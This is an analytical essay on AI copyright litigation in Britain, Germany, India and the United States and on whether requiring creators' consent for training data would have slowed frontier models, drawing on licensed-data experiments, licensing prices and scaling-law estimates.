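Getty gave up the claim shortly before closing submissions. In December, in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge, Joanna Smith, dismissed the claim because the parties had fought over it for the whole trial "at vast expense". She also required the order to record that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest that the court had ruled on it. The best-known British case on AI training therefore leaves open whether a company may train in Britain without consent. Another owner might succeed with better evidence, but most of the evidence belongs to the developer, and an illustrator suing alone could hardly afford to search for it as Getty did,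 without success.

The claim about outputs ended when Stability AI blocked the prompts that had produced the pictures used as evidence. According to Mondaq, this was probably not much of a victory, since the block covers a limited number of prompts. The block did not change what the company is allowed to train on.

Getty also probably would not have used a ban to keep its pictures out of AI models. It told the High Court of Justice that it was not trying to curtail the development of models like Stable Diffusion, only to stop companies from exploiting creators without regard to their rights. It also described its pictures, as a seller would, as highly desirable for machine learning because they come with detailed captions. In June 2026 it announced a licensing deal with OpenAI. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes the deal as a display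 agreement. A licence to display pictures does not permit training on them, so the deal is weak evidence of what Getty would do with a veto. Still, Getty sells its own image generator, so it does not object to the technology itself.

### Whether a model can be an infringing copy

The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies that someone else made. British law forbids a business from importing, selling or distributing an "article" if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the article is an infringing copy. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. A record company can use this rule to stop a shipment of pirated CDs from a factory that it cannot sue in London.

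Getty argued that the file of model weights was an infringing copy under the rule. If Stability AI had trained the model in Britain, it would have copied Getty's pictures there without permission, so making the weights there would have infringed Getty's copyright. Getty accepted that the weights stored none of the pictures, but thought this did not matter.

Smith accepted that an AI model can in principle be an article, as the law firm CMS notes, but she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* summarises the test as whether the article has at some time consisted of, contained or stored the work. Smith found that the model's weights never had. On this view, copying during manufacture is not enough. If a furniture factory photocopies a protected manual to train its workers, the manual's author can object to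 the photocopies but not to the chairs.

Getty's reading has some merit, because the rule on foreign goods depends on how someone made the article. On 16 December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that reasonable lawyers may differ on the point and that no court had considered it before. Getty was due to argue its appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled yet, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending.

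If Getty wins the appeal, it may get more than the training claim could have given it. That claim concerned only copying in Britain, which a developer can avoid by renting servers elsewhere. But if weights made by unlicensed copying are an infringing copy, a developer could not safely distribute them in Britain no matter where it had trained the model. This would come close to a consent rule for the British market. A developer might still try keeping the weights on a foreign server and sending British customers only the finished pictures, and a court would then have to decide whether it had imported anything. For now, a company may distribute in Britain a model that it trained abroad on unlicensed pictures, provided the model stores no copies of them.

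Getty succeeded only on watermarks. Smith found that Stable Diffusion had generated some iStock watermarks, and that version 2.1 had generated some Getty ones, which infringed the companies' trade marks. She called these findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope", because she could not tell whether such pictures were widespread. Stability AI had by then retired the versions concerned, and it gave the court a voluntary undertaking. Smith refused it permission to appeal. A developer can comply with a trade mark ruling like this by keeping watermarks out of its pictures, without getting anyone's consent to train.

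### Two German cases

On 11 November 2025, a week after the London judgment, a regional court in Munich decided that model weights can contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT produced recognisable lyrics in answer to simple prompts, and the court concluded that the models had memorised them. It held that memorised lyrics are legally a reproduction, even when stored only as numerical weights. OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception, but the court thought this covered the copies a developer makes to analyse a text, not a lasting copy inside the finished model.

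The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion stored none of its pictures, whereas GEMA could show that ChatGPT reproduced lyrics. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and held it liable for damages. The ban covers only nine songs that a model had memorised, and a developer can comply by preventing memorisation or by buying a licence from GEMA, which exists to sell licences. A higher court may overturn the decision. Few illustrators could use the ruling anyway, since Carlini's team found that Stable Diffusion seldom reproduces even the most repeated pictures in its training data.

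In the other case, the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg in 2023. He had already filed the suit when Ellen proposed a European lawsuit that September, believing that nobody had yet brought one. LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from an agency's website to check it against its caption for LAION-5B. The Hamburg regional court dismissed his suit in September 2024, because German law allows research organisations to copy works for text and data mining. In December 2025 the higher court in Hamburg agreed, and held that LAION was also protected by the general exception, which commercial companies can use as well. The agency's terms of use had forbidden automated downloading, but they were written in ordinary prose, and the court was not persuaded that a program in 2021 could have read them as a reservation of rights.

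This amounts to permission unless the owner opts out in a machine-readable form. Ellen had hoped that a European judge would find commercial mining unlawful, and the Hamburg judges came close to the opposite view. But the case was about assembling a dataset, and they did not have to decide whether a company may train a generator on it. The research exception that LAION relied on is also the loophole Ortiz had complained about to the Senate. Kneschke could still appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

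### Training in another country

Readers of Barnett's essay had worried that strict data laws would favour projects abroad. The claim that Getty abandoned shows that a developer may have to move very little of its operations to avoid such laws. Stability AI was a British company with staff in Britain. It rented a computing cluster from Amazon, gave researchers access to it over the internet, and did most of the training in the United States, according to Mondaq. It had an ordinary commercial reason to use Amazon's machines and may not have thought about copyright, but the copying still fell outside British law.

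Japan is the usual example of a country where a developer might go to avoid a consent rule. Since 2019, article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act has allowed anyone, including a company, to use works without the owner's consent for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying what the works express. The exception doesn't cover uses that would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, and Japanese officials have said that it doesn't protect training meant to reproduce the creative expression of particular works. Training an ordinary image generator on pictures from the open web would probably qualify. An American developer that faced a consent rule at home could rent servers in Japan, train there and bring back the weights.

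India may become another option. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that the court refused news agency ANI's request for an interim order against OpenAI. The judge tentatively read an exception for private use and research as broad enough to cover training, provided the company had copied from lawful sources, not from pirate libraries or from behind paywalls. He also found no economic harm to ANI, because the two companies work in different sectors. An illustrator competing with an image generator could more easily dispute such a finding. The ruling permits training for now, but the main case continues.

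A developer can escape a national rule by training abroad if the model's weights contain no copies, because a law on training applies only where the computers are. If the weights do contain copies, as the Munich court held for memorised lyrics, a company that sells the model in the country with the rule distributes copies there and gains little by training elsewhere. If the artists in *Andersen* could prove their theory that models contain compressed copies, it would therefore also cover models trained in Japan and sold in the United States.

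Stability AI could rent a cluster, but a developer that has built enormous data centres in the United States cannot leave so easily. It would have to find comparable capacity in a permissive country and would still depend on that country not changing its law. American developers have had little reason to try so far, because no American court has made them ask for consent. If one did, it could enforce the rule against the companies training the most capable models, at least at first.

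### Getty's second suit

Getty also sued Stability AI in the United States, where most of the copying had happened. It filed in Delaware on 3 February 2023. On 14 August 2025, with no ruling yet on the copying, it withdrew that suit and refiled in California, where Stability AI accepted that the court had jurisdiction.

The most recent major step is an order of 23 April 2026 in *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Stability AI had asked Judge Trina Thompson to dismiss six of Getty's seven claims. It did not ask her to dismiss the copyright infringement claim, which goes ahead without a ruling. She dismissed one of the six, which accused Stability AI of attaching false copyright information in the form of distorted Getty watermarks. The statute requires intent to help infringement, and Getty had described the watermarks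 in its complaint as a by-product of training. She gave Getty two weeks to try again.

The five claims about trade marks and unfair competition survived. Two of them accuse Stability AI of diluting Getty's trade marks, a claim open only to owners of a "household name". Thompson thought Getty had made a plausible case that it qualified, citing its 2.8 billion searches a year and 708,000 customers. No illustrator could match these figures. As in London, the trade mark claims concern what the model puts on its pictures, so only the copyright claim could lead to a ban on training or a price for it. Stability AI will probably defend that claim as fair use, which the court in *Andersen* has not ruled on either.

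### What the first appeal decided

The first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a now-defunct start-up, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about 10 million American judicial opinions. To train it, Ross hired a contractor to write some 25,000 memoranda, each with a question and several relevant opinions. The contractor based the questions on headnotes, short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Anyone may copy the opinions, but the headnotes belong to Thomson Reuters, which sued Ross in 2020.

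A trial judge ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the decision. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains how the court applied the four fair use factors. The purpose of the copying counted against Ross because it was commercial and served the same function as Westlaw, which Ross admitted it wanted to replace. The nature of the work favoured Ross because headnotes are mostly factual. The amount copied counted against Ross because it had taken whole headnotes when it could have used the free opinions. The effect on the market also counted against Ross because the court saw harm to Westlaw and to a growing trade in licences for AI training.

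Parts of this reasoning could help artists. Ross argued that it had copied the headnotes only as an intermediate step and never showed them to users. Makers of image generators similarly say that they extract patterns and don't republish pictures. The court answered Ross that such copying needs a justification, and that "ease is not a justification". Developers of image generators can reply that they had no free substitute for billions of recent pictures, but that reply is harder to defend because Getty trained its generator entirely on its licensed library.

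The court's treatment of licence fees matters even more, because the argument for counting lost fees as harm is circular. The owner loses fees only if training is not fair use, which is the question the court must decide. Trial judges in California had refused to count the fees for this reason. The Third Circuit counted them, but for a use it considered barely transformative, and it may not do the same for a generator.

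The court also limited the ruling's reach with a footnote distinguishing Ross's program from models that can produce original expression. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* quotes the court as calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The remedy is money, since the suit now goes back to Delaware for a trial on damages and other remaining issues. The appeal came six years after Thomson Reuters sued, and Ross had already gone out of business.

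### Bought books and pirated books

Two judges in San Francisco ruled on the training of generative models in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors had sued over the books used to train Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June that training on books was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a person reading books, absorbing them and later writing something new, according to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026). He also allowed Anthropic to buy and scan printed books. But Anthropic had downloaded millions of other books from pirate libraries and kept them in a general collection, even those it had decided not to train on. Alsup found that this collection was not fair use and ordered a trial over it.

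The part of Alsup's ruling about bought books is the worst result in any of these cases for someone who wants a consent rule. It lets a developer buy a copy of a novel, scan it and train on it even if the author has refused. The author gets at most the royalty on one copy. It is less clear how the ruling applies to pictures on the open web, because developers don't buy them but download what their owners have made visible. A developer would say it had lawful access. An illustrator whose site forbids scraping would disagree, and Alsup did not have to decide that question.

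Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but warned that training on protected works without permission would often be illegal. His concern was market dilution. A language model can produce huge numbers of competing books, which may reduce human authors' sales even if none of the books copies a sentence. Alsup had dismissed that worry, saying authors might as well complain about schoolchildren being taught to write. Chhabria thought this a poor comparison, because a child who learns to write cannot flood a market. Still, he had to rule for Meta because the plaintiffs had brought no meaningful evidence of dilution. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that his ruling covers only those thirteen authors and that he expected companies would generally have to pay.

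Chhabria's argument suits illustrators better than novelists. A publisher who wants a cover can use a generated picture the same afternoon, and the illustrator's lost commission is the sort of harm the fourth factor concerns. But she would have to prove that clients stopped hiring people because of generators trained on protected pictures. A judge would then have to accept that competition from pictures that copy nothing counts as harm under copyright law, an argument Alsup did not accept for books.

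The *Kadrey* ruling allowed Meta to train on thirteen authors' books, but part of the case continues over an allegation that Meta uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books from the pirate libraries, or roughly $3,000 each before fees. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, the National Law Review reported. By April, owners had claimed payment for 91.3% of the works, and only 350 had opted out in time, removing 1,802 works. The payment was for past copying, and the settlement gave no owner a veto. It covers Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025, and the authors can still sue over Claude's output or later copying.

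Developers can also easily avoid piracy payments in future. Anthropic paid because of where it got the books, and under Alsup's ruling a developer that buys its copies or downloads them lawfully would owe nothing.

### Pending rulings

Two further cases had reached the fair use stage by the autumn of 2026. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers claim that Anthropic infringed the copyright in about 500 songs by training Claude on their lyrics. They also allege that Claude reproduces lyrics when users haven't asked for them. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic*, the publishers say in their complaint that when Claude was asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, it gave the words of "American Pie".

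Judge Eumi Lee heard the arguments on fair use on 21 October 2026 without ruling. The publishers relied partly on dilution, citing nearly 120,000 requests to Claude for new lyrics in six months. Anthropic answered that they could not name one instance of market harm, and Lee also questioned the claim, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. A request for a song doesn't show that anyone would otherwise have paid for one, so an illustrator who relied on the number of generated pictures would face the same objection. Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence at that hearing. Nine days later she called its arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about Claude's output, according to Atkins (2026), in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. On 4 November a judge dismissed the claims in the publishers' second suit, which covers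 more than 20,000 songs, but allowed them to file again.

The larger case is in New York, where the New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over 10.8 million works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court on 4 September 2026 to rule that its training was fair use, and that the court had not decided by 2 November. Two days before OpenAI's request, the federal government told the court that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* (Eslinger, 2026). The judge need not agree with the government, and the Third Circuit set the same statement aside as irrelevant to Ross's program. But anyone relying on American courts to impose a consent rule now faces opposition from the executive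 branch.

A decision in either case would bind only the parties until an appeals court took it up. After the Ross decision, the National Law Review found no pending federal appeal on whether training a generative model infringes copyright. Even after an early ruling in California or New York, therefore, other developers could argue the point again for a year or more.

### Money or an injunction

If the publishers or the artists defeat the fair use defence, they will still have to persuade a judge to issue an injunction, an order to stop. In American courts, an owner usually has to show that money would not make up for the harm. In *Concord*, Anthropic agreed in January 2025 to maintain filters against reproducing lyrics in Claude's answers. The publishers also asked Lee to bar it from training on their lyrics while the case continued. She refused in March 2025, finding that money could compensate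 them for any harm, according to Music Business Worldwide.

She also thought the request was too vague. The publishers had listed 500 songs but described the list as incomplete, and they had not made clear whether Anthropic would have to retrain existing models. TechTarget's *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use* quotes her as writing that an order to do so could impose "unforeseeable costs". A judge may be more willing to grant an injunction after a full trial, but a company that licenses its works for a living, as Getty does, will still find it hard to argue that money can't compensate it. An illustrator who refuses to license her work to any AI company has a better argument for a ban, but she is less able to pay for the years of litigation that come first.

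Some plaintiffs ask for more than an order to stop. In October 2026 the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic and asked the court to have unauthorised copies destroyed, including any in the model weights. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) comments that an order covering the weights would be "a remarkable remedy". Such an order would also be equivalent to the disgorgement that the Concept Art Association called for in 2022. So far it is only a request, and the owners would presumably have to prove that the weights contain their lyrics.

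Even without an injunction, damages might have nearly the same effect as a consent rule. American law allows up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. At that rate the books in *Bartz* would have cost Anthropic $72 billion, nearly fifty times what it paid. If an appeals court held that training on scraped works was not fair use, a developer that kept scraping could hardly claim an honest mistake. It would have a strong reason to ask permission first and to leave out the works of anyone who refused. But these damages are generally available only for works that the owner registered before the copying began. Other owners would have to prove an actual loss, which might be close to nothing for one drawing among billions. To avoid large claims, a developer could therefore license the catalogues of publishers, studios and picture agencies, and keep taking unregistered drawings from the web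 at little risk.

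## Would a consent rule have slowed the most capable models?

If the artists had won a consent rule, it would have given safety advocates more time only if it also covered the text and code that frontier models mostly learn from, and only if developers could not easily replace the data they lost. Whether a rule about pictures would have extended to text is mainly a legal question. How much losing the data would have slowed developers is an empirical question. AI companies and their critics have both made strong claims about it, and researchers have since tested some of them.

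### From pictures to text

A statute requiring consent for training would probably cover both pictures and text, since copyright protects both. A court victory over Stability AI would have been a less reliable precedent for text. American judges decide fair use case by case, and an illustrator's best evidence of harm, the commissions she lost to a generator, doesn't show harm to the market for novels or newspapers. By the end of 2023, authors, music publishers and the New York Times were suing over text, so a consent rule for language models was more likely to come from their cases than from *Andersen*.

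A rule limited to pictures would still have affected frontier models a little, because most of them now accept pictures as input. A Swiss public project that added pictures and sound to its existing language models provides some evidence of how much this matters. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a preparatory study in which a researcher taught a small Llama model to read pictures. Extra training on about 57 billion tokens of uncaptioned pictures raised its score on questions about documents from 67% to 71%. The gains then flattened, and with the most picture training the model got worse at text. A developer short of pictures would probably have a model that is worse at reading pictures but reasons about as well as it would have otherwise.

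### What AI companies told governments

OpenAI gave the best-known warning in December 2023, when it told a House of Lords committee in written evidence that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers almost everything people write or draw. It added that training only on public-domain books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting experiment but would not meet the needs of today's citizens. Talkie's developers later ran roughly that experiment when they trained the model on text from before 1931.

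Meta told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that no market could license all the data developers need. It argued that developers would have to find millions of owners and that a fair royalty on any one work would be tiny. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the same office that copyright liability could kill or badly hamper AI development. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race for AI would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use.

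These statements are weak evidence that a consent rule would slow AI down. The companies were lobbying against such a rule and had good reason to exaggerate its effects. OpenAI's sentence is about copyrighted material, which includes nearly all recent text, even text whose owners have sold a licence or let anyone use it for free. A model can therefore depend on copyrighted material and still have every owner's permission. If Meta is right that no single work is worth much, a developer loses little when one owner refuses.

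Campaigners for creators had an incentive to argue that a consent rule would not hold AI back. Ed Newton-Rex, who once led the development of a music generator at Stability AI, founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models trained with permission. He told a publishers' forum in Washington that licensing would place some extra burden on AI companies, but that their models would be "just as capable, just as powerful", according to Publishers Weekly. This is a good argument to put to a legislator who wants both a healthy publishing industry and advanced AI, but it is awkward for an alliance with safety advocates, because if Newton-Rex is right, the rule would gain them hardly any time.

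### What it would cost to pay the writers

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what developers would have paid people to write their training text from scratch. It covers 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. The training costs come from earlier estimates of spending on each model's chips and electricity and, for a few models, staff salaries. The text costs assume that a writer types 30 words a minute, which leaves virtually no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $150 for a 70,000-word novel and $2.1 billion for a trillion words.

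Even at this rate, the text for every model would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the yearly revenue of ten companies. It exceeded 10% of revenue for eight companies and 100% for three. They meant these figures to be low. By their method, the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560 to write, but its publishers spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing.

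The estimate shows, as intended, how much unpaid work developers have used, but it is a poor guide to the price of a licence because the text already exists. A blogger who wrote for pleasure loses nothing measurable when a model trains on her posts, so she might accept a few dollars for all of them. Other owners would want far more than Kandpal and Raffel's rate. The *Bartz* settlement paid about $3,000 per book, twenty times their figure for a novel, although that was compensation for piracy, not a price negotiated in advance. A few owners would refuse at any price, and a calculation in dollars can't account for them.

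Kandpal and Raffel also describe ways developers might reduce the bill. A company could pay a royalty from its revenue instead of a lump sum. It could use each text more than once, since an earlier study found that a model loses little when it trains on the same data four times. It could also look for the cheapest mix of data and computing power, whereas developers have so far treated data as nearly free and tried to make the best use of their chips.

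### Language models without unlicensed text

Kandpal and Raffel then joined a larger group that tried to build a good language model without any unlicensed text. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), the group collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, old books, parliamentary debates, open-source code and transcripts of freely licensed YouTube videos. They accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. They also rejected sources they suspected of "license laundering", which means reposting a protected work under a free licence without the right to grant one.

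The group trained two models with 7 billion weights each, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. On standard tests they did about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained in 2023 on unlicensed text with similar budgets. The model trained on one trillion tokens beat comparable models on more than half of the tests, and by a wide margin on programming. It did worse on questions about everyday situations, possibly because the collection has little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports. Qwen3 8B, which the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both models on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair because Qwen3 8B had 36 times the training budget of one model and 18 times that of the other.

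With the same training budget, permitted text was nearly as good as unlicensed text. It is less clear whether there is enough permitted text for a much bigger budget. To reach two trillion tokens, the group had to use some sources up to 16 times, which they considered excessive.

The pattern of strengths weakens the case for a consent rule as a way to make AI safer. Programmers and scientists often publish under open licences, whereas bloggers and novelists seldom do. Limiting a developer to permitted text would therefore weaken its model most in knowledge of daily life and least in programming and science, the subjects most useful for building better AI. Barnett wanted to slow dangerous abilities more than harmless ones, but this rule would tend to do the reverse.

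Newer models of this kind remain small. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion weights and was trained only on the Common Pile. In its developers' tests, it did better than other open models of its size but worse than the two 7-billion-weight models. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes the training data for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, which combines freely licensed text with material that owners licensed specifically to the project. These specific agreements are closer to what the artists meant by opt-in, because someone who put a free licence on an article in 2012 permitted any use but probably wasn't thinking of language models.

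### Image generators without scraped art

The evidence that developers can manage with much less data is better and older for pictures. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes CommonCanvas, a family of generators trained on about 70 million Creative Commons-licensed pictures, less than 3% the size of LAION's collection. Human judges rated the largest generator about as good as Stable Diffusion 2. Most of the pictures had no useful captions, so the developers used an AI model to write them.

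CommonCanvas was trained only on freely licensed photographs, but this did not avoid every copyright problem. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows one of its models producing recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader. The model may have learned the characters from photographs of toys and costumes. Photographers can license such pictures even though Disney has not agreed to the use of its characters.

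Another project, *Opt-In Art* (2024), went further and tried to remove art from the training data altogether. Its generator was trained only on photographs, and an artist's style could be added later from a few examples. Before filtering, 315 of 10,000 sampled photographs contained some artwork, such as a tapestry or a logo, and after filtering 72 did. *Opt-In Art* also estimated that a third of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, more than 191 million, contained artwork. That gives a rough idea of how many pictures Stability AI would have had to license or do without if artists alone had a right to refuse.

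Companies already sell such generators. *Dream machine* (2026) lists Adobe's Firefly, Getty's generator, Bria's image and video models, and Moonvalley's video generator Marey as products trained on licensed material. Outsiders can rarely check these claims. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the pictures used to train Firefly had come from AI generators, including Midjourney, whose developer had not asked artists for permission. Still, given that these products exist, a consent rule would more likely have changed who got paid than ended commercial image generation.

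### What happens when developers respect opt-outs

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss study, is the most direct experiment on language models. The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a large public collection of educational web pages. They removed all pages from sites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers by January 2025, including pages collected years earlier, which reduced the text by 8%. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion weights, one on the full collection and one on the reduced collection, using 100 billion tokens for each.

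Across ten tests of general knowledge, the model that respected opt-outs averaged 42.8 and the other 42.5. Without one of those tests, it would have trailed by 0.3 points, and both gaps are negligible. Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, as if all had opted out, and the average was 42.6.

They found a gap in medicine, where large publishers had blocked crawlers. In a longer experiment, they trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and then on another 100 billion, either with or without the blocked medical sites. It scored 63.0 on questions about biomedical research with those sites and 61.4 without them. The model that respected opt-outs from the start was also worse at handling facts from tables and lists, and more easily misled by false statements designed to fool it.

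Two limits affect what the experiment can show about a slowdown. A model with 1.5 billion weights cannot store much information, so the missing text might harm a larger model's performance more, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. And because both of the main models trained on the same number of tokens, the experiment measured the effect of losing particular sites, not of running short of text. A frontier developer that had already used all the text it could find would face both problems.

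Opt-outs also removed less than they seemed to. Fan and colleagues found passages of 50 consecutive tokens from New York Times articles in 0.35% of documents in the full collection and 0.27% in the reduced one. Most of the overlap remained, largely because other websites had republished the articles.

The method later worked on a far larger model. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens and applied current opt-outs to crawls going back to 2013. They lost about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If they could not obtain a site's robots.txt, they treated its text as usable. Xu and colleagues, who developed the next version, concede that models with fully public data and methods still trail models whose developers publish only the weights. The difference can't be attributed to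 the opt-outs, because Xu and colleagues also mention the rising cost and complexity of development, and a university project has less money than Meta or Alibaba.

### A price for books and a price for pictures

Whether paying $3,000 per book, as in *Bartz*, would slow developers down depends partly on how the total compares with what they spend on computing. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital investments in 2025, mostly servers and data centres.

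An ordinary picture from the web would sell for far less than $3,000. Reuters reported in 2024 that Photobucket, an old photo-sharing site, was discussing prices between 5 cents and $1 per photograph with AI companies. The table takes its number of pictures from CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web pictures. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined these pictures for signs of their owners' wishes.

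| Works | Price each | Total | Compared with OpenAI's computing, 2024 | Compared with Alphabet's investment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 482,000 books in the settlement | $3,000 | $1.4 billion | 21% | 1.6% |
| 7 million books, about as many as Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries | $3,000 | $21 billion | 300% | 23% |
| 191 million artworks behind Stable Diffusion 1.4 | $1 | $191 million | 3% | 0.2% |
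| 12.8 billion web pictures | 5 cents | $640 million | 9% | 0.7% |
| 12.8 billion web pictures | $1 | $12.8 billion | 183% | 14% |
| 12.8 billion web pictures | $3,000 | $38 trillion | 5,500 times | 420 times |

Whether a consent rule would have slowed the most capable models depends almost entirely on the price of licensing. At $3,000 per picture, licensing the web's pictures would cost more than the annual GDP of the United States, but at 5 cents it would be a minor expense for a leading company. The same is true of text. Apertus's 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, would cost about $24 billion at Kandpal and Raffel's rate and $480 billion at the settlement's price per word.

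These totals leave out the cost of asking permission. If clerks earning only $3.85 an hour spent one minute on each of the 12.8 billion pictures, their wages would come to $820 million, more than the pictures themselves would cost at 5 cents each. Developers would therefore buy from agencies and platforms that control millions of pictures, and ignore an illustrator who has forty pictures. If the law set a fee instead, developers wouldn't have to ask, but the rule would work like a tax.

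### When silence means no

Unlike a tax, a consent rule lets owners refuse. Most owners will never say anything, so how the law treats silence matters more than the price. Xu and colleagues provide a rare measurement from MINT-1T, a public collection of web pages and their pictures. Removing only the sites that had opted out cut the collection by about 2%. Keeping only the sites listed in their database of robots.txt files would have cut it by about 96%. The second figure shows how much of the web a developer loses if it may use only what it has checked. It does not predict the loss under an opt-in rule, because a site's presence in the database does not mean its owner agreed to training, and many of the missing owners might agree if asked.

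Published scaling laws allow a rough estimate of what such a loss would mean for a language model. These are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs in order to predict a model's error from its size and its data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind arrived at

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations. Suppose a developer can afford 9 × 10²⁵ of them, around four times the usual estimate for GPT-4, and would have had 15 trillion tokens without any rule.

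An opt-out that removes 8% of the text would delay the developer by only about three weeks. With the full collection, it could have reached the same error with about 9% less computing, and Epoch has estimated that the computing used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If an opt-in leaves 4% of the text, or 600 billion tokens, and the developer can use each token four times at no loss, the delay is a year and a half, because the full collection would have allowed it to reach the same error with a tenth of the computing. Epoch's reanalysis of Hoffmann's data gave somewhat different constants. With those, the developer would have needed about a third of the computing, and the delay is about nine months.

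These delays assume that a developer cannot find any substitute for the missing text, so they are probably too long. The formulas also describe prediction error, which is only loosely related to dangerous abilities, and DeepMind fitted its version to much smaller models. The contrast between three weeks and nine months or more is more reliable than either number. Of the rules that people have seriously proposed, only an opt-in that counts silence as refusal could have noticeably slowed frontier models. Grace thought even a short delay would be valuable, and by her standard nine months is a good result. But to get it, the artists would have had to win their strictest demand, extend it to text and keep it in force for years.

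### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Developers have been reducing their dependence on human text for reasons that have little to do with copyright. In 2024 Epoch estimated that they would use up the stock of public human text some time between 2026 and 2032. One substitute is synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights released in December 2024, on a mixture that was about 40% synthetic. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that had written much of the synthetic text, on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science.

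This doesn't free developers from human text, because GPT-4o had learned from the web. If a consent rule let companies keep their existing models, they could use those models to write replacements for whatever owners withheld. The rule could prevent this by treating the output of a model trained on unlicensed text as unlicensed too. Kandpal and colleagues kept generated text out of the Common Pile because nobody had settled whether such output counts as unlicensed.

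Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for human examples. The developer gives a model equations, coding tasks or other problems whose answers a program can check, lets it try many times, and adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1-Zero this way without showing it any human-written solutions. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Xu and colleagues used the same kind of training, among other methods, on models whose training data excludes opted-out material. Their smaller model scores up to 20 points higher in mathematics when it reasons at length before answering.

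R1-Zero started from a model that had been trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens, so the experiment does not show that a developer could skip that stage. It is unclear how well reinforcement learning works on a model trained on only a twenty-fifth as much text. But a consent rule adopted today would restrict an input that accounts for less of the progress than it did in 2022. The recent gains are also largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and open licences are common.

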